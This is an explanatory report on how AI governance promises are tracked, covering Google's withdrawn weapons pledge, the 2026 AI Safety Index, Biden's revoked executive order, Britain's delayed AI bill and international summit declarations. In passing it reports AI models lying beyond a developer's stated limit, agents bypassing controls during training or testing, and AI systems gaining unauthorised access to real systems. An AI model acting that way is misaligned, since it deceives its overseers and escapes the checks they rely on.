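Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together, including on national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

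Google withdrew its pledge not to build weapons publicly and on a known date, so later military work would not break a promise still in force. The new principles are much harder to check, because they call for "appropriate oversight", which is a matter of opinion, whereas whether Google builds weapons is a question of fact. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

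### The AI Safety Index

The institute's index, published in July 2026, is the broadest attempt to grade such policies alongside companies' other safety work. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

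| Company | Score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

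The institute's scores are safer to cite than its letter grades. It gives OpenAI a C+ in one place in its text but a C in its table. The table appears to be right, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and the institute seems to round down throughout. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given OpenAI a C+ and Anthropic a B-, so the headline that no company got more than a C+ depends on rounding down.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to the index, Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, whereas OpenAI's framework still provides for halting development at the highest level of risk. Google's and OpenAI's frameworks already included conditions about competitors before Anthropic's rewrite in February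 2026, so Anthropic did not start the trend, though it may have made it more acceptable.

Anthropic still received the best grade for its framework, a B-, because the reviewers judged the whole document, including its thresholds and provisions for outside review. But they also recommended that the company reverse its change on pausing.

Mistral's objection that the index penalises open models has some merit. One indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from disabling safeguards by retraining a model, which a company that publishes its weights can hardly do. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish weights and scored higher, and a company with open weights can still publish a whistleblowing policy. Axios cautioned that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

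The evidence was also slightly out of date. The reviewers graded version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, although version 3.3 had taken effect eight days before the cut-off. They also graded xAI's August 2025 framework, although xAI had revised it in December.

### Grading a policy and checking whether a company followed it

The reviewers graded safety frameworks on what companies had written, so a company could earn a B- for a detailed policy and then ignore it, or get a low grade despite taking careful precautions. Other parts of the index cover conduct, such as the tests companies ran and the harm their products caused, but the reviewers did not check whether each company had done what its framework promised. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

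To check whether a company followed its safety policy, outsiders need the version in force at the time and evidence of what the company did. They had both when xAI released a coding model that lied more often than xAI's published limit allowed. For Anthropic's four lapses in 2024, they had only the company's admission, without which they could not have known, for example, that a round of tests had finished three days late.

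Anthropic has since promised to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers will assess procedure, not outcomes, so they could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time with the right approvals without judging whether its conclusions were sound. The review would still show whether Anthropic followed those procedures, which the index leaves open, and this matters more now that California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

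## Government promises after a change of leader in the United States and Britain

When a government changes hands, the leader who drops a promise has often campaigned against it. In the United States, Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI within hours of taking office. In Britain, two successive Labour prime ministers have neither kept nor withdrawn a promise to regulate the most powerful models.

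### An order written as a list of tasks

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their commitments to the White House. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Officials have to follow it, but outsiders generally cannot sue if they don't, so for the public it works much like a voluntary commitment.

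Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was unusually easy to track because most of it consisted of tasks with dates. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its partners split it into 150 requirements, which they published in a spreadsheet about two weeks after Biden signed the order. According to Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), 42 requirements had no deadline, and 94% of the other 108 were due within a year. More than 50 federal bodies led at least one requirement each, and the Department of Commerce led 24.

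The most contested task fell to the Commerce Department, which had 90 days to start requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and their red-teaming results. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government compel companies to act. Companies had volunteered in July 2023 to test their models, but the order required them to show the government the results.

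The deadlines probably helped. Stanford's researchers had earlier studied two AI orders from Trump's first term and a 2020 law, and found that agencies verifiably completed a considerably higher share of tasks with deadlines than of tasks without them. They also suggested that the schedule was tight for political reasons, since a new president could revoke the order.

### Counting the finished tasks

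The White House kept its own record in a series of fact sheets, all favourable. In January the White House (2024) reported that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days. In July it reported the same for the 270-day actions, and in October it announced that agencies had finished everything due in the first year on schedule, "more than one hundred in all".

Stanford's spreadsheet had separate columns for the status according to the White House, the status according to the responsible agency, and the status that an outsider could verify. The researchers marked a task "implemented" only if they found sufficient public evidence apart from the fact sheets. Their two published checks, in Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) and Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*, came out as follows:

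| Check | Tasks due, all complete according to the White House | Stanford: implemented | Stanford: in progress | Stanford: no conclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, January 2024 | 21 | 11 (52%) | 8 (38%) | 2 (10%) |
| 180 days, April 2024 | 69 | 49 (71%) | 11 (16%) | 9 (13%) |

Between 90 and 180 days, the agencies' success rate rose from 52% to 71% if tasks in progress are excluded, and barely changed, from 90% to 87%, if they are counted. The researchers reported the 90% figure in February 2024 but led their 180-day update with 71%, so comparing those two figures would wrongly suggest that agencies had slowed down.

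The gap between the two records doesn't show that the White House was lying. The Department of Homeland Security had a good reason not to publish its assessments of how AI could endanger power grids and other critical systems. The researchers also found nothing beyond the fact sheet to confirm that the Department of Transportation had set up a working group, and that department had less excuse.

Some of the disagreement was also about what "complete" means. The White House counted the requirement for companies to report safety tests as complete once Commerce had begun to use its powers. Stanford HAI marked it as in progress, partly because the department hadn't disclosed which companies had to report, and partly because the department had to keep collecting and evaluating the information. A tracker needs a separate status, such as "in force", for continuing duties like this one, because they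 can't be finished.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, provided a third check. It found that the government's personnel and technology offices had made and carried out initial plans to recruit AI staff, according to FedScoop. The budget office had reported more than 150 hires and expected another 94 by the end of summer 2024, which fits the White House's figure of over 250 that October.

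The White House's claim that it completed every action due in the first year is harder to confirm. The number of actions is plausible, because 94% of Stanford's 108 dated tasks is about 102. But the Stanford researchers last updated the statuses on 18 June 2024 and published no count after the 180-day one. For the 30 or so tasks due between May and October, the main evidence of full completion is the White House's own statement.

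### What ended on 20 January 2025

According to The National (2026), the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, saying it "hinders AI innovation" and imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on the technology. Trump revoked the order on his first day. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th among 78 revoked Biden orders and memoranda and gives no reason specific to AI.

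Three days after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) argued that the order had placed burdensome requirements on companies, which would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which Trump signed the same day, told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI.

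Most of the finished work was out of reach of a revocation. Axios (2024) had predicted in December that the hundred-odd deadlines agencies had already met would be difficult to reverse, and that tasks due after the handover were at greater risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer by an AI policy group, went through the main programmes in the first week. With later developments added, the picture is this:

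| Work under the order | State in January 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and guidance, such as the government's guide to managing generative AI risks | Published | Stayed available |
| Companies' reports on training and safety tests | In force, confidential | Ended |
| Rule to make those reports quarterly | Proposed, never final | Frozen for review |
| Rule on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services | Proposed, never final | Frozen for review |
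| Budget office memos on how agencies use and buy AI | In force | Trump ordered revisions within 60 days; the main memo was later rescinded |
| Pilot scheme giving researchers computing power | Running, due to end in January 2026 | No immediate closure expected |
| AI Safety Institute | Running | Renamed in June 2025 |

Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that "the executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded" (*Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That is true of the reports the order required, but the duty on companies had no completion date and was in effect until Trump revoked the order. This duty gave the government its only mandatory access to information about frontier models, but it takes up only a few of the 150 rows in Stanford's spreadsheet.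 The percentage of tasks completed therefore doesn't show what ended with the order.

The same article gives a range of views. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter, had complained the previous summer that America would "deliberately hamstring" itself while China pressed ahead. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI and optimistic about the new administration, thought the order was too long but said he strongly agreed with parts of it, and declined to name anything harmful in it. Alondra Nelson, who had worked on AI policy for Biden, called the move a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement".

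### Why a successor may do this

A new president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders because both hold the same authority. Only a law passed by Congress could have required Trump to keep the programme going, and Congress had passed none. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* noted that Washington had struggled to legislate on AI at all.

A new president cannot repeal a statute by order, and an agency that wants to undo a final regulation normally has to propose the change and take public comments first. Under Biden's order, the health department had finalised a rule requiring transparency about the predictive algorithms in certified medical software, so a new administration could not simply delete it. The two Commerce rules on reporting were still proposals, so a general freeze on new regulations was enough to stop them.

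Trump's own AI orders are just as fragile. Both January 2025 orders include the standard statement that they create no right anyone can enforce against the government, and a later president could revoke them in a single line.

Biden's order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over cyberattacks, so Trump reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House in March 2025 under the laws on emergencies. He wrote that the emergency itself remained in effect. Biden had relied on that emergency for the rule on foreign cloud customers, so part of the rule's legal basis outlasted his order.

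### An institute with three names

Revoking the order did not close the AI Safety Institute, because Commerce had created it under older powers, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many people had assumed the institute would go too, because the Biden administration had announced it a day after the order. More than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, had asked Congress to establish it in law, and members of both parties had sponsored bills to do so.

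In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security measures. The institute's tasks changed less than its name. According to the department, the centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It would also evaluate foreign AI systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

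By November 2026 the AI Safety Institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The institute's old government web address now opens NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose first sentence copies the 2025 statement with "AI" changed to "SI". All 16 signatories of the White House commitments belonged to the institute's consortium, which appears to have become the "NIST SI Consortium". Someone who searches for the original names could easily conclude that the institute and its consortium had closed.

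Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the US centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and that in August members of Congress began asking why. The centre had no permanent leader, after one director lost the job within days of being hired and the next resigned within months. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will soften the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

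The centre still produces some guidance, and it helped write ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents bypass their controls during training or testing. A tracker should therefore log the centre's guidance and test reports separately, because a single entry reading "institute still operating" would be accurate but would miss the main loss.

In June 2026 Trump returned to the idea of government checks before release, this time as a voluntary measure. Under his new order, developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press, and both versions ruled out compulsory licensing. PBS reported that Trump had declined to sign an earlier version because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

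Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. Outsiders therefore couldn't list what participating companies had agreed to do. Biden's scheme was little more transparent, because the public never learned much about how the companies' confidential reports worked.

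### What people did with the old record

Biden's fact sheets moved to the National Archives along with the 2023 commitments, under a banner warning that the material is "frozen in time" and that some links may not work. Stanford kept its spreadsheet online with a notice that updates had stopped because Trump had rescinded the order. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* presents the spreadsheet next to the researchers' 2022 study of the first-term Trump orders, which had found weak and inconsistent implementation. This usefully lets readers compare how well two administrations carried out their own instructions. The last addition, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), came out three days before the revocation.

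The record of earlier commitments has also helped people judge later ones. In October 2026, after AI companies had signed a short voluntary accord at Trump's White House, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, pointed out in an Associated Press report published by KSL that the accord lacked the Biden-era commitments' specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. That comparison would have been much harder to make without the wording of the 2023 commitments.

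The Biden White House's detailed list of actions completed under its AI executive order could also help opponents, since officials whom Trump had told to review everything done under the order could start from that list. Although the revocation undid a commitment of Biden's, it counts as a kept promise in a record of Trump's. His administration accurately announced that he was "fulfilling his promise" to revoke the order.

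### Early access for British testers

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, wanted government experts to examine new models before the public could use them. In June 2023 he said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. At the end of the Bletchley summit, on 2 November 2023, he announced that governments and leading companies had agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. His government set up an AI Safety Institute to do this testing.

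The announcement did not specify how long before release the testers would get a model, or what kind of access they would have. That made the promise hard to score, because an hour with a finished chatbot and a month with a version without safeguards would both count as access.

Politico made the first public check in April 2024 and reported that three of the four developers had yet to comply. Their explanations were mostly practical. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that the testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected to companies having to satisfy a separate body in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

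The record then improved, beginning with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. After Labour won the general election in July, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and then OpenAI's o1, publishing their results in November and December. Unlike the American reporting duty, the promise survived a change of governing party.

In February 2025 Labour also renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, with a focus on crime and national security and not on bias or free speech. Both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other, but the British institute kept a much larger budget.

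A tracker should have one row per model for this promise, showing the release date, the date the testers got access, and what they could do with that access. Companies and the institute disclose these facts only when they choose to, so many cells would stay empty.

### The promised AI bill

Companies gave access to their models voluntarily and could still withdraw it. Labour's June 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Guardian later reported that ministers first intended a short, narrow bill that would have required companies to hand over models to the institute for testing. If Parliament had passed it, Sunak's voluntary arrangement would have become law.

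The plan slipped repeatedly:

| Date | Source of the statement | What it meant for the bill |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Labour manifesto | Binding rules promised, with no date |
| 17 July 2024 | King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme | Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but no AI bill was on the list |
| November 2024 | Peter Kyle, technology secretary | Legislation within the next year, to make companies' voluntary agreements binding |
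| February 2025 | Labour sources quoted by The Guardian | Not before the summer, as ministers sought to align with the Trump administration |
| June 2025 | The Guardian | A wider bill, also covering copyright, in the next session of Parliament |
| September 2026 | A parliamentary committee | A call for a dedicated AI bill, which still did not exist |
| December 2026 | Andy Burnham, prime minister | International principles should come first |

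The explanations for the delay changed along with the dates. In early 2025 the concern was that regulation would put Britain out of step with Washington and make it less attractive to AI companies. By June the concern was that a narrow bill would leave out copyright, over which ministers were in dispute with musicians, writers and the House of Lords. Kyle moved to another department in September 2025, two months before his deadline passed.

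Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer, has focused on international action. On 30 November 2026 he called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that international principles should come before the British bill that the committee wanted. The National reported that his government hopes to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing", and that he would outline his ideas at the group's December meeting in Florida. He cited a recent surge in cyberattacks as the reason to act.

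There is a sensible argument for this order. Britain cannot match America or China in computing power or number of developers, as The National observed, so a British law would mostly govern foreign companies. Those companies could delay products in Britain instead of changing them, and agreed principles would make the threat of delay less useful. But the manifesto did not make binding rules conditional on other countries, and Burnham's condition has no deadline. If the bill waits for the Manchester summit in November 2027, it will come more than three years after the promise.

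British courts would not enforce a government promise of this kind. In a 2008 case about a promised referendum on a European treaty, the High Court held that such a promise was a matter for politics, not the courts.

### Logging a revocation and a delay

The American entry is easy to write. The order's status is "revoked", and the revocation has a date, published reasons, and an official document that cites the order by number, so even people who disagree with the decision can agree on what happened.

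The British entry has no such document. Much of the evidence for the delays comes from press reports quoting unnamed sources, and ministers could truthfully say at every stage that they still meant to legislate. A manifesto covers a whole parliament, which can run until 2029, so strictly speaking Labour hasn't yet broken the promise. A tracker whose only verdicts are "kept" and "broken" will have to show the bill as pending for five years.

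It is better to log each dated statement as a smaller promise. Kyle's promise to legislate within a year has a clear result, because the year ended without a bill. The main entry can then stay open and list the number of missed dates, the latest explanation and the next promised date, though there is currently no such date. The tracker should also record changes in what was promised, because "delayed" describes only the timing. A short bill on testing, a broad bill that includes copyright and a bill that waits for the G20 are three different plans.

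A continuous entry for each promise is more important when the prime minister changes but the governing party does not. Burnham inherited the manifesto promise because it was Labour's, not Starmer's. But he had given no deadline himself, and journalists tend to judge leaders by their own words. Without a continuous entry, the count of missed dates in effect restarts with each new minister.

### The case for letting new governments change course

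The best defence of the revocation is that Trump told voters he would do it. If his predecessor's order had bound him, an administration that lost the election would have gone on setting policy through instructions that Congress never approved. Supporters of the reporting duty had more than a year to get it into law and failed. The difficulty of passing laws is also a safeguard, because it means lasting duties on companies need broad support.

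Circumstances also change. Biden's advisers wrote his 2023 order when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and some details, such as a reporting threshold based on training computation, were likely to need revision. The order directed the Commerce Department to keep the threshold up to date. Trump's approach changed too. By June 2026, after 17 months without the old reporting duty, he had signed an order that invited the government to examine new models before release.

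This argument defends the decision to change policy. It is a weaker answer to Nelson's complaint that nothing replaced the old duties at the time, and it fits Britain badly because Labour's election mandate was for the bill, not a delay. Labour would have a stronger case if it withdrew the promise, as Trump withdrew his predecessor's order, and argued openly for international principles.

A mandate to change policy does not extend to the record of past policy. Trump could revoke the order while the National Archives kept Biden's fact sheets. His administration could also have regulated more lightly and kept publishing test reports, and a voluntary framework would still be voluntary if companies' customers could read it.

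## Summit declarations and the scoring of states

Labour's AI bill was one party's promise to its own voters. Since 2023 governments have also made promises about AI jointly, in declarations at international meetings. Joint promises are harder to follow, because a state can let one lapse without revoking anything and no single government has to answer for it. The main texts are these:

| Date | Text | Who backed it | Most checkable promise | Follow-up body |
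|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Meet again in 2024 | None named |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Proposals for shared risk thresholds by the next summit | The next summit, in Paris |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Nothing specific on frontier AI | The next summit, in New Delhi |
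| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | None | Several voluntary platforms |
| September 2026 | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 leaders; nine more countries joined later | Explore creating an international institution | Proposed only |
| November 2026 | Paris Declaration | Six governments (nine on one list) and ten companies | Public repository of test results | None; signatories will explore a "cooperation mechanism" |

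### The thresholds promised in Seoul

At Bletchley, governments agreed on an agenda to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI's risks and develop policies to match, while recognising that national approaches "may differ". The only item with a date was a hope of "meeting again in 2024", and they met in Seoul that May. The UK government lists the countries "represented" at Bletchley, not signatories, and records that New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

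The Seoul summit produced two main government texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a Ministerial Statement the next day, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose "severe risks" without suitable safeguards, for example by helping someone acquire a biological weapon or by evading human oversight. They aimed to have proposals ready for the French summit in early 2025. Companies had agreed a day earlier to set their own thresholds, but their text lacked the common standard that the ministers planned.

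Accounts of the promise differ in how strongly they describe it. The UK government announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The law firm Freshfields wrote more cautiously in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that they had "set the ambition" to do so. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Adopted Declaration on Commitments to Address Severe AI Risks*, classifies the agreement as a "design requirement", which suggests a rule about how companies must build models, although ministers had only agreed to work on proposals.

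The Paris summit adopted no shared thresholds. Its statement commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but did not report on the threshold proposals that ministers had promised to prepare for Paris. There were still no shared thresholds 21 months later, when Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the newest declaration had no shared risk limits. Officials may have exchanged proposals in private, so a tracker shouldn't record that nobody did any work. It can record that the Paris summit ended without an agreed threshold and that later summits did not set a new date.

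### Why the list of signatories keeps changing

DW (2025) reported that the Paris statement called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". According to Tech Monitor, it also covered the digital divide between countries, and its signatories formally discussed AI's energy consumption for the first time at an international forum. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signatory countries, including China, France and India.

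The United States and Britain did not sign, apparently for different reasons. JD Vance, the US vice president, warned in Paris against "excessive regulation". A British spokesperson told The Guardian that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Britain said it agreed with much of the statement and signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity the same day. A record that lists both countries only as "did not sign" would therefore omit that the United States objected to regulation while Britain wanted a firmer text.

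A year later both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, along with China, Russia and Iran. The text in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) helps explain why. It does not use the word "safety", and it seems to contain nothing that a government could break. The signatories "take note" six times of a charter, platform, network, set of principles or playbook, and they describe nearly all of these as voluntary. They also recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

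| Country | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | UN call 2026 | Paris 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not at launch | Disputed |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A tracker that counted signatures would show the United States leaving in 2025, returning in early 2026 and leaving again, although its position on regulation hardly changed in those 20 months. The texts of the declarations varied much more. The number of signatories is also a poor measure of a declaration's strength, since the broadest agreement in the table commits its signatories to the least.

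Any total for endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration needs a date, because published counts differ. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February. The embassy's list has 89 entries, including the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. Late endorsements would explain the increase.

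### The leaders' call at the UN

The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a stricter text on 21 September 2026, during the week of the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the official copy, lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. It refers to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

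The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. However, no signatory committed to act by a specific date or promised a law making testing mandatory. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the statement does not define the thresholds, a gap ministers had set out to fill in Seoul.

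The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at launch. At the Security Council two days later, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body and wanted countries to build their own expertise, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). In his speech to the General Assembly, President Trump had ruled out American support for any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, so the fact that China didn't sign doesn't show that it rejected the aims.

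Unlike most of these texts, the call had a follow-up within weeks. Stubb and Støre hosted a virtual meeting in October, by which time nine more countries had signed, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start with a pilot for sharing incident reports securely, including near misses, as aviation does. If a group of countries adopts the idea, it will be easy to check whether the pilot exists.

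### Two lists for the Paris Declaration

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of whom joined by video. The French presidency published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

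The official copies also list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch page, dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI and the civil society groups.

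The Dutch list of governments looks like an attendance list, because it consists of France and the eight other countries whose leaders took part according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), which drew on a French communiqué. Stanciuc and the Canadian technology site BetaKit both reported six endorsing governments, although Global News counted Japan among the first to endorse the text. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the Finnish president confirmed his country's support for the declaration, while Downing Street confirmed only that the British prime minister took part. Six is the better-supported figure, but the declaration is still open for signature, and a tracker should ask the governments of the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone before recording whether they have signed.

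The wording also differs: in the French and Dutch copies, the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian copy leaves out verification. Canada's page apparently went up about an hour before the French one, so it may reproduce an earlier draft. The discrepancy is small, but verification is what would let outsiders test everything else, and each government could truthfully cite its own official copy.

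### The repository and the other Paris promises

The most useful promise in the declaration is to publish the "non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format and create a shared public repository. This "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. The researchers who scored the White House commitments had to search for company documents one by one, and a common format would spare others that work. Global News noted that it would also make models comparable and reduce reliance on companies' cryptic warnings about their own products.

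The signatories did not name a host or an opening date for the repository. "Our evaluations" could mean tests by companies, government institutes or both, and the text does not specify who decides what is sensitive. A repository containing one old test protocol would arguably meet the wording. It would be better to start an entry now with a few indicators, such as whether the repository is public, how many signatories have contributed, and whether it includes results for each company's newest model.

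Developers made two further promises about specific conduct. The first is to install mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This excludes copies that other people run after a company releases the model weights. The second is to support evaluation by independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could claim to comply without changing anything.

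Governments promised secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers who want to report systemic risks. This is probably the easiest government promise to check, because a researcher can look for the channel in each country. Governments also recognised a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, but did not promise to pass any.

The United States took part in the meeting through its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but did not sign the declaration. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the 20 companies that accepted the Seoul commitments, only five signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration "lacks teeth". Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to anything in the statement, but that it would never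 work without regulators and people to follow up.

### Repeated promises and missing progress reports

Common methods for testing frontier models come up in nearly every text. Governments wanted "evaluation metrics" and "tools for safety testing" at Bletchley, thresholds in Seoul, and common standards in both autumn 2026 texts. In New Delhi they recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for tools, benchmarks and good practice. Nine months later in Paris, governments and companies promised a repository that could hold benchmarking tools and test protocols, but did not mention the Commons. Of the six governments on the shorter Paris list, all but Bahrain had also endorsed the New Delhi text.

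Repeating a promise can be reasonable, because models change quickly and a sentence about testing written in 2023 needs updating. But readers can tell progress from repetition only if the new text reports what happened under the old one, and these texts don't. The New Delhi Declaration does not name any earlier AI summit. The Paris Declaration says several initiatives, including the Seoul company commitments and the leaders' call at the UN, "laid the groundwork". It doesn't mention that several of the Seoul companies missed their deadline for a safety framework, including Mistral, which signed the Paris text.

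The clearest exception, made outside the declarations, is the scientific review of AI risks that governments backed at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio chaired the review, which has since become the recurring International AI Safety Report. Because it has a named chair and published editions, anyone can see whether it continues. However, it covers the science, not whether governments have kept their commitments.

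### How the G7 Research Group scores promises

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which is independent of the G7 governments, has published reports since 1996 on how well members have kept their summit promises. The G7 is a forum of seven large democracies (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States), in which the EU also takes part.

Its analysts go through the documents of each summit and extract every commitment, often several hundred. They choose roughly two dozen and write guidelines on what would count as keeping each one. They then look for relevant action between that summit and the next, usually about a year, and give each member one of three scores:

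- **+1:** full or nearly full compliance
- **0:** partial compliance, or work in progress
- **−1:** no compliance, or action against the commitment

The group averages the scores and converts the average to a percentage by adding 1 and multiplying by 50. If five members get +1, two get 0 and one gets −1, the average is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, which converts to 75%.

The scale's percentages are easy to misread. If all eight members have started work and none has finished, the average is 0 and the published figure is 50%. In the study of the White House commitments, 50% meant that companies had met half of the indicators, so matching percentages don't show that companies and governments did equally well.

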